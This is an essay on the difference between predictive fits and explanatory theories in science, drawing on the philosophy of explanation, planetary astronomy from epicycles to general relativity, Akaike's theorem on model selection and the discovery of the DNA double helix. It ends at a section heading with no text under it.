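# Explanatory theories and predictive fits: why some scientific models hold under conditions they were not built from

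## What separates a fit from an explanation

A predictive fit is a model chosen because it reproduces a body of data, with no claim about what produces the data. An explanatory theory is an account of what produces the data, so it implies what would happen under different conditions. The two can be hard to tell apart while conditions stay the same, because both may forecast accurately. They become easier to distinguish under a perturbation, which is any change to the conditions under which the model's data were collected, whether or not an experimenter causes it. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s what an explanation needs besides accurate prediction. Machine learning researchers now face a similar problem, because they build models that match very large data sets and then use them in conditions the data did not cover.

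An explanatory theory of what produces the data can be wrong. A fit can also keep working in new conditions for reasons nobody has identified.

### Observing a reading and setting one

The usual illustration is a barometer. When air pressure falls, the needle falls and storms become more likely, so a low reading is a useful warning. Pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm. Some invented numbers make the difference exact. Suppose that someone keeps a record for 200 days with a barometer that follows the pressure perfectly:

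| Air pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 40 | 30 |
| High | High | 160 | 8 |
| All days | | 200 | 38 |

A storm came on 30 of the 40 days with a low reading, so the chance of a storm given an observed low reading is 75%. The chance is 5% given a high reading and 19% over all days.

*Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, by the philosopher Woodward (2000), describes a way to test whether the needle itself matters. Each day a random number generator picks "high" or "low", and the experimenter moves the needle there and nails it in place. Over another 200 days of the same weather, the generator would pick "low" about 100 times. Because the pick doesn't depend on the air pressure, those 100 days should include about 20 with low pressure and 80 with high pressure. There would be about 15 storms on the low-pressure days and 4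 on the high-pressure days, or 19 in 100. The chance of a storm when the needle is nailed low is therefore 19%, the same as the overall rate, and it is also 19% when the needle is nailed high.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. P(storm | low) is the probability of a storm given that someone observes a low reading, here 0.75. P(storm | do(low)) is the probability given that someone sets the reading low, here 0.19. Setting the needle is an intervention, which means it sets one variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl's framework represents this by deleting the equation that ties the needle to the pressure and leaving every other equation unchanged.

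### Explanation as deduction

The account of explanation that most shaped the modern debate did not distinguish these cases. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". In one of its examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before rising. The particular facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that the water is hot. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when they warm, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The glass warms and expands first, so the mercury has more room and sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands and rises. Anyone who knew these facts and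 laws could have deduced both movements.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on such an argument. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must need a general law, the premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true. None of these conditions depends on whether the event has happened yet. So the same argument is an explanation if someone offers it after the event and a prediction if they offer it before, a difference Hempel and Oppenheim called merely "pragmatic". They therefore held that saying a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed is at best an incomplete explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

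The model appealed to Hempel and other early defenders partly because it did not take causation for granted, which they thought needed analysis and hoped to reduce to regularities in what happens. But if a storm followed every fall of the barometer's needle, and that regularity counted as a law, "the needle fell" would satisfy the model as an explanation of the storm, even though the needle does not cause the storm. A defender can reply that the regularity is not a law, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes, no account of what makes a generalisation a law has won general acceptance.

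The standard counterexample, a flagpole and its shadow, avoids that dispute because its law, that light travels in straight lines, is not in question. If the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon, a 9-metre pole casts a 12-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law, and this deduction seems to explain why the shadow is that long. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the angle and the law. The second deduction is just as valid and would be a sensible way to measure the pole, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height.

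The philosopher Wesley Salmon added a different kind of case. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and Mr. Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so Jones will not become pregnant. The deduction is sound, but the pills are irrelevant. Salmon argued that the premises in both examples leave out the cause. In the earlier example, the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Defenders of the deductive model found this unhelpful as it stood, because it relied on the notion of causation, which they wanted someone to analyse.

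### Woodward's account

Woodward answers that complaint by tying causation to what happens under interventions. He holds that an explanatory relationship is one that could, in principle, be used for manipulation and control. An explanation must let us answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, when a gas in a rigid container at 300 kelvin and one atmosphere is heated to 360 kelvin, its pressure rises to 1.2 atmospheres. We can deduce the new pressure from the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, and Hempel and Oppenheim required only such a deduction. The law also shows that the pressure would have reached 1.5 atmospheres at 450 kelvin, and that it would have been lower in a larger container. Woodward separately requires an explanation to provide this further information.

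The requirement sorts the counterexamples correctly. Sawing three metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow from 12 metres to 8, but lengthening the shadow, say by holding a board in the light just beyond its tip, leaves the pole 9 metres high. Jones would still not become pregnant without the pills.

This account depends on what counts as an intervention, and Woodward uses a drug trial to set out the conditions. The experimenter's decision must be the only reason a patient's treatment changes. It must affect recovery only through the drug, which isn't the case if patients recover partly because knowing they are in the treatment group gives them hope. It must also be uncorrelated with other causes of recovery, which isn't the case if healthier patients are more likely to get the drug. A natural process that meets these conditions is also an intervention, and this is what scientists mean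 by a natural experiment.

These conditions are themselves about causes, which raises a worry about circularity. Woodward concedes that the account cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. The reply is that the definition does not presuppose the relationship under test. To learn whether the needle causes storms, one has to know how the nail got there and whether that process could affect storms by some other route, and one can know both without already knowing whether the needle causes storms.

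Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) describe the interventionist account as the dominant approach to explanation in philosophy of science. The account covers only causal explanation, and some philosophers think there are other kinds, such as the arithmetical explanation of why nobody can divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children. Others object that the account always favours the most detailed explanation available, because more detail answers more questions about how things might have gone. On rival views, some theories carry over to new conditions because of properties such as unification.

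### Invariance and its degrees

A relationship is invariant if it continues to hold when other things change. Almost any regularity is invariant to some extent. Woodward's example is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 were dimes, which would still have been true if Mars had been elsewhere in its orbit. The changes that matter for explanation are interventions on the variables in the relationship itself. Putting a penny into the pocket does not turn it into a dime, and moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather. On Woodward's account, a relationship that holds under no such intervention explains nothing, however reliably it has held so far.

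Above that threshold, invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force with which a spring resists being stretched by a distance X. It holds for small stretches and fails when the stretch is large enough to break the spring. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range of masses and distances, but fails where general relativistic effects become important. In some pairs of relationships, one range contains the other. The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, so it holds wherever the ideal gas law does and also in some conditions where the ideal gas law fails. In many other pairs, neither range contains the other, so there is no simple way to say which relationship is more invariant.

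In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo gave an example that Woodward also uses. If you drive a car along a flat, dry road and record how far down the gas pedal is and how fast the car goes, you may get a very accurate curve. The curve still holds when you intervene on the pedal, so on Woodward's account it explains the car's speed to some degree. But it will fail if there is a hill, a headwind or a change of fuel, while the principles of mechanics and thermodynamics governing the engine hold through all of these changes. Hitchcock and Woodward, in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, call the pedal explanation shallow, like saying that salt dissolved because someone put it in water, and contrast such explanations with deep ones such as Newton's explanation of the tides. A deeper explanation, in this sense, covers more ways in which the thing being explained could have gone differently,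 which is different from applying to more things. Joining Boyle's law for gases to Galileo's law for falling bodies gives a statement that covers more systems but provides no further information about what the pressure of a gas depends on.

### Five tests, in order of severity

We can use the same ideas to roughly rank the tests a model can face. Our example is the barometer rule "forecast a storm when the reading is low, and no storm when it is high".

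1. The data that went into building the model. The rule is right on 182 of the 200 days in the table. A bare list of the 38 dates on which storms came would be right on all 200, and it would be useless the following year. This is overfitting: matching the accidents of a sample so closely that predictions on new data get worse.

2. A held-out test, on data that played no part in building the model but come from the same conditions. Over another 200 days in the same place the rule should again be right about 182 times, while the list of dates has nothing to offer. The score needs a baseline, a deliberately simple method that a more complex model must beat before its success counts for anything. Forecasting "no storm" every day would be right 162 times.

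3. A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which people use the model. Some shifts do little harm. In a season with low pressure on 120 days out of 200, a low reading still means a 75% chance of a storm. Others are ruinous. Carry the barometer to a mountain town, where the air is thin enough to keep the needle low all year, and the rule forecasts a storm every day. If the town has the same 38 storms, the rule is right 38 times.

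4. An intervention. With the needle nailed at random, the rule is right on about 19 of the 100 "low" days and 81 of the 100 "high" days, which is no better than tossing a coin.

5. A question about a quantity that nobody asked the model to predict, such as how far the needle would drop on the way up a tower. The rule has no output for this. A theory on which the reading depends on the weight of the air overhead does.

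Philosophers call success on the first test accommodation, which means success on evidence that a theory's makers built it to match. Success on the fifth is usually novel prediction, which means success on evidence they did not build it to match.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar ranking for machine learning researchers. In this ranking, a purely statistical model predicts only while conditions stay the same. A causal graph, which records which variables affect which, also supports predictions under distribution shifts and interventions, and a physical model built from differential equations adds physical insight. The paper answers "yes" to whether a model can be learned from data only for the statistical model, and puts question marks beside the others. A model's form does not determine its rank, because differential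 equations can, as Schölkopf and colleagues note, correctly describe how a system changes over time without capturing the mechanism behind it.

An algebraic example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that more held-out data cannot replace an intervention. Let X be the rain on a field, Y the height of the crop and Z the harvest, and let U and V be random variation. With numbers filled in, one model has Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V. Substituting for Y in the second equation gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. A second model has Y = 2X + U and Z = 7X + W as its basic equations, so height has no effect on the harvest. The two models make the same predictions about any field we only observe. If a farmer trims the crop by one unit, whatever the rainfall, the first model predicts that the harvest falls by 3, and the second predicts no change.

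Nobody can rerun the past to find out whether a particular patient would have avoided heart failure by taking up exercise a year earlier. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) argues more generally that no experiment is enough to answer a counterfactual question, and that an answer always rests on assumptions about the mechanism. Experimenters can still test the mechanism in other cases, including on quantities that were not used to build the model.

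The tests are ordered by how severe they typically are, but a model can pass a harder test and fail an easier one. Haavelmo's pedal curve holds under an intervention on the pedal but fails when the car reaches a hill, which is a distribution shift and so typically the easier test.

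## Planetary motion from epicycles to Newton

Astronomers could predict where the planets would appear long before anyone knew what moved them. Ptolemy did this in the second century, in the *Almagest*, by combining circles, and later astronomers adjusted the circles for some 1,400 years. Johannes Kepler replaced them with ellipses in 1609. In 1687 Isaac Newton showed that a law of gravitation leads to such ellipses. Astronomers later used the law to make correct predictions about a comet and a planet that had played no part in its construction, although its predictions for Mercury were slightly wrong.

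### Circles upon circles

Seen from Earth, a planet usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but occasionally it stops, moves backwards for weeks or months, and then resumes its course. Greek astronomers modelled this by having the planet move around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle, the deferent. The planet appears to move backwards on the inner part of the epicycle, where the two motions oppose each other.

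The construction can have more than two circles. In general the planet's position at time t is

x = r₁ cos(2πt/T₁ + a₁) + r₂ cos(2πt/T₂ + a₂) + …

y = r₁ sin(2πt/T₁ + a₁) + r₂ sin(2πt/T₂ + a₂) + …

where r is a circle's radius, T the time for one turn and a the starting angle. Each circle therefore adds three numbers that an astronomer can adjust to match the observations.

A few circles can closely approximate a planet's motion. Mars follows an ellipse and moves fastest when it is nearest the sun. One model of this motion has a main circle, whose centre is offset from the sun by 14% of the circle's radius, and an epicycle, which has 4.7% of that radius and turns twice in each Martian year. The model's error in Mars's position is never more than about 1% of the main radius. Two more circles reduce the error to below 0.1%.

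A path built from epicycles is a sum of circular motions, which mathematicians call a Fourier series. *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success* (Forster 2006) points out that, by Fourier's theorem, enough circles can approximate any planetary path as closely as we like. They can also approximate paths that no planet would follow, and in 2008 Santiago Ginnobili and Christián Carman published a set of epicycles that draws Homer Simpson.

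*From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* (2024) dismisses the idea that Ptolemy was doing Fourier analysis as "Good math, bad history". Ptolemy did not keep adding circles until the errors disappeared. In *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, the mathematical physicist Giovanni Gallavotti credits the systematic use of epicycles on epicycles to Copernicus rather than Ptolemy. Copernicus still needed epicycles after moving the sun to the middle. According to *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse*, this was partly because he measured the planets' motions from the centre of the Earth's orbit and not from the sun.

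Still, a close fit from circles is weak evidence about what moves the planets. Forster argues that any model with an extra circle includes the model without it, since the extra circle can have a radius of zero. So adding a circle can never make the best fit worse, whatever the planets are doing. A neural network trained on orbits has a similar freedom. The circles also left open questions that an account of the planets' motion should settle. An observer on Earth sees only a planet's direction, so, as Gallavotti notes, Ptolemy could have made both of Saturn's circles ten times larger without changing any forecast. The distances of the planets remained an open problem for ancient astronomy. And because each planet had its own circles, an astronomer with a perfect set for Jupiter could have learned nothing from it about a planet that nobody had seen yet.

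### Kepler's laws

Kepler's first law is that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, a point off to one side of the ellipse's centre. The second is that a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet speeds up as it approaches the sun. The third, which Kepler published in 1619, is that R³/T² is the same for every planet, where R is the planet's average distance from the sun (strictly, half the length of the ellipse) and T is its period.

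*Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference* (Myrvold and Harper, 2002) lists modern values for the six planets Kepler knew, with distances in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the average distance from the Earth to the sun.

| Planet | Distance R (AU) | Period T (years) | R³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 0.2408 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.7233 | 0.6152 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1 | 0.99998 | 1.000 |
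| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.555 | 29.42 | 1.008 |

Kepler's laws do not explain why the orbits are ellipses, or why the ratio of the square of a planet's period to the cube of its average distance from the Sun is the same for planets of such different sizes. They can't be used to calculate what that ratio would be around a heavier star. They also treat each planet as if the others were not there, so they can't predict how one planet's motion would change if another came close.

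### Newton's law of gravitation

Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. For a planet on a circular orbit, the third law follows in a few lines. The planet covers a distance 2πR in a time T, so its speed is v = 2πR/T. A body moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at v²/R, which here comes to 4π²R/T². The sun's gravity produces an acceleration of GM/R², where M is the sun's mass and G is a constant. Setting the two equal gives

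R³/T² = GM/4π²

The planet's mass has cancelled, leaving only the sun's mass on the right-hand side, so every planet has the same ratio. The same formula applies to moons, with the planet's mass in place of the sun's. Jupiter's moon Io orbits at 0.00282 AU in 1.77 days, and in the units of the table its ratio is about 0.00096. So Jupiter must have roughly a thousandth of the sun's mass.

Newton also reasoned in the opposite direction, showing that if the planets' periods follow Kepler's third law, their accelerations must be inversely proportional to the square of their distance from the sun. Myrvold and Harper use this to treat each orbit as a separate measurement of the sun's pull. They calculate from each orbit the acceleration a body would have at 7 AU, where there is no planet. The six results lie between 0.8055 and 0.8120 AU per year per year.

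Newton's law also implies that Kepler's laws are not exact. Each planet pulls on the sun, and allowing for this raises Jupiter's ratio by about 0.1%. The planets also pull on one another. When Jupiter and Saturn are closest, Jupiter's pull on Saturn is about 1/200 of the sun's, enough to bend Saturn's path measurably away from an ellipse. Forster concludes that, since the ellipses are only approximate, some sufficiently elaborate set of circles fits the real paths better than Kepler's laws do, so anyone who judged theories by fit alone would have to prefer the circles.

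### Halley's comet

The six planets keep to narrow bands of distance from the sun. The philosopher Howard Stein asked what evidence Newton had against a force that follows the inverse-square law inside those bands but departs wildly from it in the gaps between them. Myrvold and Harper reply that such a hypothesis loses the agreement between the six measurements and has nothing comparable to replace it. That is a good reason to expect the law to hold in the gaps, though it could still have failed there.

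A comet soon provided a test of Newton's theory. Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar orbits, and concluded in 1705 that they were the same comet. On the orbit Halley calculated, it comes within 0.58 AU of the sun and travels out to about 35 AU, more than three times as far as Saturn.

The two intervals between those visits were about 76 and 75 years. A simple baseline, adding their average to the last date, puts the comet's next closest approach to the sun in the spring of 1758. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut instead calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the comet, and found that Jupiter would delay it by 518 days and Saturn by 100, compared with its previous trip. In November 1758 he announced that it would pass closest to the sun in the middle of April 1759, give or take a month. An amateur astronomer sighted the comet on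 Christmas Day, and it made its closest approach on 13 March 1759, about a month before Clairaut's date and a year after the baseline's.

### Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers then found that others had recorded it 17 times since 1690, mistaking it for a star. They could not find an orbit that fitted both the old observations and the new ones, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, puts the discrepancies in the 1840s at 50 to 100 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

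Astronomers suggested that the old observations were bad, that a comet had struck Uranus, that the planet had a massive moon, or that some medium was slowing it down. Another possibility was that gravity behaves differently so far from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier, who took up the problem in Paris in 1845, regarded this as a last resort. He looked for an unknown planet beyond Uranus and used Newton's law to calculate where it would have to be.

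On 18 September 1846 Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory to ask him to search for the predicted planet. The letter arrived on the 23rd. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart and found a star that was not on the chart. By the next night the star had moved. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, gives the observed longitude as 327°24′ and Le Verrier's prediction as 326°32′, an error of 52 arcminutes, or a little less than one degree. Krajnović's figures, from later work, give an error of 59 arcminutes.

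The predicted orbit was much less accurate. John Couch Adams in Cambridge had made a similar calculation but did not publish it until after the discovery, and the two men went wrong in the same direction:

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Eccentricity (0 for a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
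| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

When the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce saw how different the real orbit was from the predicted one, he called the discovery a "happy accident". The discovery was luckier than it first looked, but the theory did give Neptune's direction. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in 1822. Before then Neptune was ahead and pulled Uranus forwards, and afterwards it was behind and pulled Uranus back. The date of the change therefore shows roughly where Neptune was. Distance is harder to recover, because a heavier planet further out would have nearly the same effect. Le Verrier made the same points in his own defence in 1848, arguing that a mistake in direction would have spoiled the fit. But he had been too confident about the distance, stating that its average must lie between 35.04 and 37.90 AU.

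The error in distance began with the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no theory behind it. The rule puts the planets at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ AU, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. It was published before anyone knew of Uranus, and it gave 19.6 AU for that planet, whose distance is 19.2 AU. It also gave 2.8 AU for a gap between Mars and Jupiter, where astronomers later found the asteroids. The rule had made good predictions outside the data it was based on, and Le Verrier and Adams both used it for their first guess at the next planet's distance. It gives 38.8 AU for that planet, Neptune, which is at 30.1 AU.

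### Mercury

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. Its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, moves forward by about 575 arcseconds a century, and the pulls of the other planets account for about 532 of these. In 1859 Le Verrier reported the unexplained remainder as 38 arcseconds, which the American astronomer Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. At that rate the discrepancy would take more than 8,000 years to reach one degree.

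Le Verrier kept Newton's law, as he had for Uranus, and proposed an unseen planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. That same year an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing such a planet cross the face of the sun. The press called it Vulcan, but nobody ever confirmed that it existed. An unseen body was a sensible explanation in both cases, and only searching the sky could show that it was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury.

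A small change to Newton's law could also account for the discrepancy, as Asaph Hall suggested in 1894. Newton had proved a formula linking the rate at which an orbit turns to the exponent in the force law. If the force falls off as the distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, Mercury's orbit turns by the extra 43 arcseconds. But the same exponent should make the moon's orbit turn by about 140 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the moon's motion had ruled that out.

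Albert Einstein accounted for the difference in November 1915. In general relativity, a planet's perihelion advances in each orbit by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

where c is the speed of light, a is the average distance and e the eccentricity of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43.0. Every quantity in the formula was already known from other measurements, so there was nothing to adjust. The effect shrinks with distance from the sun, which is why Newton's law could be so accurate for Uranus and still fail for Mercury.

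### Simplicity and Akaike's theorem

Scientists usually say they prefer Kepler's ellipses to a model with many circles because the ellipses are simpler, but it is less obvious why simplicity should be a reason to believe a model. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued, without assuming that nature is simple, that when data contain errors, a model's simplicity helps us estimate how well it will predict.

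They relied on a theorem that the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. It uses the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, which is higher when the fit is closer. Forster and Sober define a model's predictive accuracy as follows. Gather a set of data, choose the values of the adjustable numbers that fit it best, and measure the log-likelihood of a new set of data from the same source. The predictive accuracy is the average result over many repetitions. Akaike proved that, under certain conditions, we can estimate it from a single set of data:

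estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood of the best fit − number of adjustable parameters

A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that y is really equal to 2x, and that each measurement of y has a random error whose standard deviation we know to be 1. Seven measurements come out like this:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2.8 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 14.4 |

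We fit a straight line, which has two adjustable parameters, and a degree-five polynomial, which has six. With errors of this kind, the log-likelihood is −6.43 minus half the sum of the squared misses.

| | Straight line | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared misses | 4.77 | 0.37 |
| Log-likelihood of the best fit | −8.82 | −6.62 |
| Parameters | 2 | 6 |
| Akaike's estimate | −10.82 | −12.62 |
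| True average on new measurements | −9.98 | −12.18 |

The polynomial fits the seven points much better, but the line still scores better on Akaike's estimate. We invented the data, so we can check this. The last row gives the average log-likelihood of each fitted curve on new measurements at the same seven values of x, and it is higher for the line. The polynomial's extra parameters let it fit the errors in the first seven points, which raised its log-likelihood there by 2.20 relative to the line. New measurements have different errors, so fitting the old ones lowers its average log-likelihood on new data by 2.20 relative to the line. This is overfitting, and it explains the size of Akaike's penalty. On average, each unnecessary parameter raises the log-likelihood by half a unit on the old data and lowers it by half a unit on new data, so the log-likelihood on the old data is too high an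 estimate for new data by one unit per parameter.

The estimate isn't always right. Myrvold and Harper warn that chance variation in the scores can be larger than the differences between them. If we repeated our example many times with new errors, the polynomial would get the better score about one time in eleven, even though the true relationship is a straight line.

Kepler's laws would plausibly beat any set of circles by this standard, as Forster says, because each circle adds three parameters. But nobody has proved that the conditions of Akaike's theorem hold for planetary models. Forster adds that the theorem does not help when a model has at least as many parameters as there are data points, which is where overfitting is worst.

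### New data from the same source

A more basic limit of the theorem is that the new data in the definition must come from the same source as the old. In the terms of the barometer example, Akaike's formula estimates the score on a held-out test without holding out any data, but it does not estimate the score under a distribution shift or an intervention. Forster himself drew this distinction in *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science* (2002), where he limits Akaike's explanation to "interpolative" accuracy, meaning accuracy on repetitions of the same experiment, as opposed to "extrapolative" accuracy, which is accuracy on a wider range of data.

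Myrvold and Harper show that a model can work well within the range of its data and fail outside it. They draw 100 values of x between −1 and 1 and let y be 10e^(−x²) plus random errors, so the true curve is a single hump. They then fit sums of sines and cosines to these points, and five terms tend to work well. But every curve of this form repeats whenever x increases by 2, so at x = 2 the fitted curve returns to its value at x = 0, which is about 10. The true value at x = 2 is about 0.2.

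They make the same point with the planets. Kepler's third law differs from Saturn's period in the table by 0.4%, while a polynomial in R with six adjustable parameters can fit all six planets exactly. If astronomers kept measuring only those six planets, with increasing precision, the polynomial would predict better and eventually have the better Akaike score. At 7 AU, between Jupiter and Saturn, the polynomial gives a period of 19.2 years and Kepler's law gives 18.5. At the distance of Uranus, the polynomial gives minus 620 years, while Kepler's law gives the actual period of 84 years.

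As the 7 AU figure shows, the polynomial can be wrong between the planets as well as beyond them. Myrvold and Harper find Forster's word "interpolative" misleading because the theorem does not cover gaps in the data either. In *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, the statisticians Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020) propose alternatives to Akaike's formula for cases where the new points differ from the old ones.

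Myrvold and Harper conclude that statistical methods cannot be the whole of scientific inference. In their view, extending Newton's law to new distances was justified because the planets' orbits gave agreeing measurements of a cause, the sun's pull. The coefficients of a polynomial do not measure such a cause. Forster also objects that Akaike's score does not count the third law in Kepler's favor, but he is more hopeful about statistics. He suggests leaving out a whole planet and testing how well the data on the others predict it. With the figures in the table, the third law fitted to the five inner planets gives Saturn a period of 29.5 years, close to the actual 29.4, while a polynomial that passes through the same five planets gives 52.8. This test is much harder than leaving out a few observations of each planet, but it can only check predictions at distances where there is a planet to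 leave out.

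## The double helix of DNA

Newton's theory is a law about forces, whereas the double helix is a theory about a shape. In early 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick, working in Cambridge, proposed an arrangement of atoms for DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary information in cells. They built it to agree with X-ray photographs and known chemistry. Biologists then used it to predict the density of DNA from growing bacteria, the order of bases in newly made DNA and the behaviour of DNA when heated, none of which had been used to build the model. Nearly all of these successful predictions depend on how the bases pair rather than on the coiling, so in 1976 researchers could still propose a rival structure with the same pairs and hardly any net coiling.

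### What went into the model

Chemists had recently worked out the formula of a single DNA chain. Its backbone is a long row of alternating sugars and phosphate groups, and each sugar carries one of four bases: adenine (A), guanine (G), cytosine (C) or thymine (T). A and G are purines, which have two rings of atoms, while C and T are pyrimidines, which are smaller and have one. Nobody knew how many chains a DNA molecule contained or how they fitted together.

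The best evidence came from X-ray photographs of DNA fibres that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling took at King's College London. Each photograph shows a pattern of spots made by scattered waves. It records how strong each wave is but not where its peaks fall, so researchers cannot calculate the structure directly from the spots. As Klug (2004) explains in *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix*, they can instead build a model, calculate the pattern it would produce and compare that with the photograph.

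Franklin found that DNA takes one form (A) in fairly dry air and another (B) in damp air. The photograph of the B form has an X in the middle, which is characteristic of a helix. The spacing of the spots shows that the helix makes a full turn every 34 ångströms (Å, ten-millionths of a millimetre) and that the bases are stacked 3.4 Å apart, so there are ten to a turn. Franklin had also concluded that the phosphates were on the outside and found that crystals of the A form have a symmetry known as C2.

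Most of this was unpublished. Franklin's colleague Maurice Wilkins showed Watson the photograph, and Max Perutz, who sat on a committee overseeing the King's work, gave Watson and Crick a report that included the symmetry. In *Molecular Structure of Nucleic Acids*, Watson and Crick (1953) wrote that their structure rested "mainly though not entirely on published experimental data". A year later they conceded that formulating the structure without the King's data would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible".

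Watson and Crick had three other pieces of information. Erwin Chargaff had measured the bases in DNA from many sources and found about as much A as T and about as much G as C, although the ratio of A to G varied. Chemists also knew the usual lengths and angles of the bonds, and how close unbonded atoms can come to each other. The third piece came in the last week of February from Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office. Some of the hydrogen atoms in a base can sit in either of two places, and Donohue pointed out that Watson had been using the wrong forms while trying to pair each base with another of its own kind.

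### The structure

Two chains wind around a common axis, with their backbones on the outside and their bases on the inside. Each step along a chain rises 3.4 Å and turns 36 degrees, so ten steps complete a full turn and rise 34 Å. At each step, a base on one chain pairs with a base on the other.

The two backbones stay the same distance apart, so every pair of bases must have the same width. Two purines would be too wide and two pyrimidines too narrow, so a purine (A or G) must pair with a pyrimidine (C or T). Hydrogen bonds narrow the choice further, because each one needs a hydrogen atom on one base to face an atom on the other that attracts it and has no hydrogen in the way. When the bases are in their correct forms, A and T can form two of these bonds, and G and C can form three. If A were opposite C, two hydrogens would face each other at one place, and two atoms without hydrogens would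 face each other at the next.

Chargaff's ratios follow from the base pairing, since every A pairs with a T and every G with a C. Watson and Crick knew of the ratios and cited them, but in Klug's account Watson found the pairs by fitting shapes together, and the ratios followed as a consequence. It is therefore unclear whether the model accommodated the ratios, which matters if a theory gains more support from evidence it predicts than from evidence it accommodates.

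The two chains run in opposite directions. Each chain has a direction because its phosphates join carbon 3 of one sugar to carbon 5 of the next. The C2 symmetry means the structure looks the same after a half-turn about an axis at right angles to the fibre. Two parallel arrows that both point up would both point down after the turn, so the pair looks unchanged only if one arrow points up and the other down. Watson had been building a model in which both chains ran the same way and each step turned only 18 degrees, which pushed neighbouring sugars too close together. Crick realised what the symmetry meant and changed the angle to 36 degrees, which made the chain easier to build.

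The two pairs have almost the same shape and fit either way round, so the bases along one chain can come in any order. That order determines the order of bases on the other chain. If one chain is ATTGC, the other, read in its own direction, must be GCAAT.

Watson and Crick noted in a single sentence that the pairing of bases suggested a way for DNA to copy itself. In a foreword to *The Polymerase Chain Reaction*, edited by Mullis, Ferre and Gibbs (1994), Watson recalled that Crick had wanted a lengthy discussion. They published one five weeks later, in *Genetical Implications of the Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid*. The two chains separate, and each acts as a template for a new partner by collecting the matching bases.

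### Pauling and Corey's triple helix

A few weeks before Watson and Crick finished their model, Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had proposed a structure with three chains, with the phosphates packed together along the axis and the bases pointing outwards. Their phosphates kept their hydrogen atoms, but the fibres in the X-ray work were a salt of DNA, in which the phosphates have lost those atoms and carry negative charges. Charged phosphates at the centre would repel one another, and Watson and Crick could not see what would hold the chains together. Some of the atoms in Pauling and Corey's model also seemed too close together.

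Watson and Crick had made a similar mistake in November 1951, when they spent a week building a model with three chains and the phosphates inside. Watson had misremembered how much water the fibres contained. When Franklin came to see the model and asked where the water was, they told her there was none.

These structures conflicted with facts chemists already knew, so their failure did not show that the double helix was right. Watson and Crick called it "unproved" in April 1953, because the published X-ray data were too poor to test it rigorously. Wilkins and colleagues then spent about seven years collecting better photographs and comparing them with the model.

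### Heavy and light nitrogen

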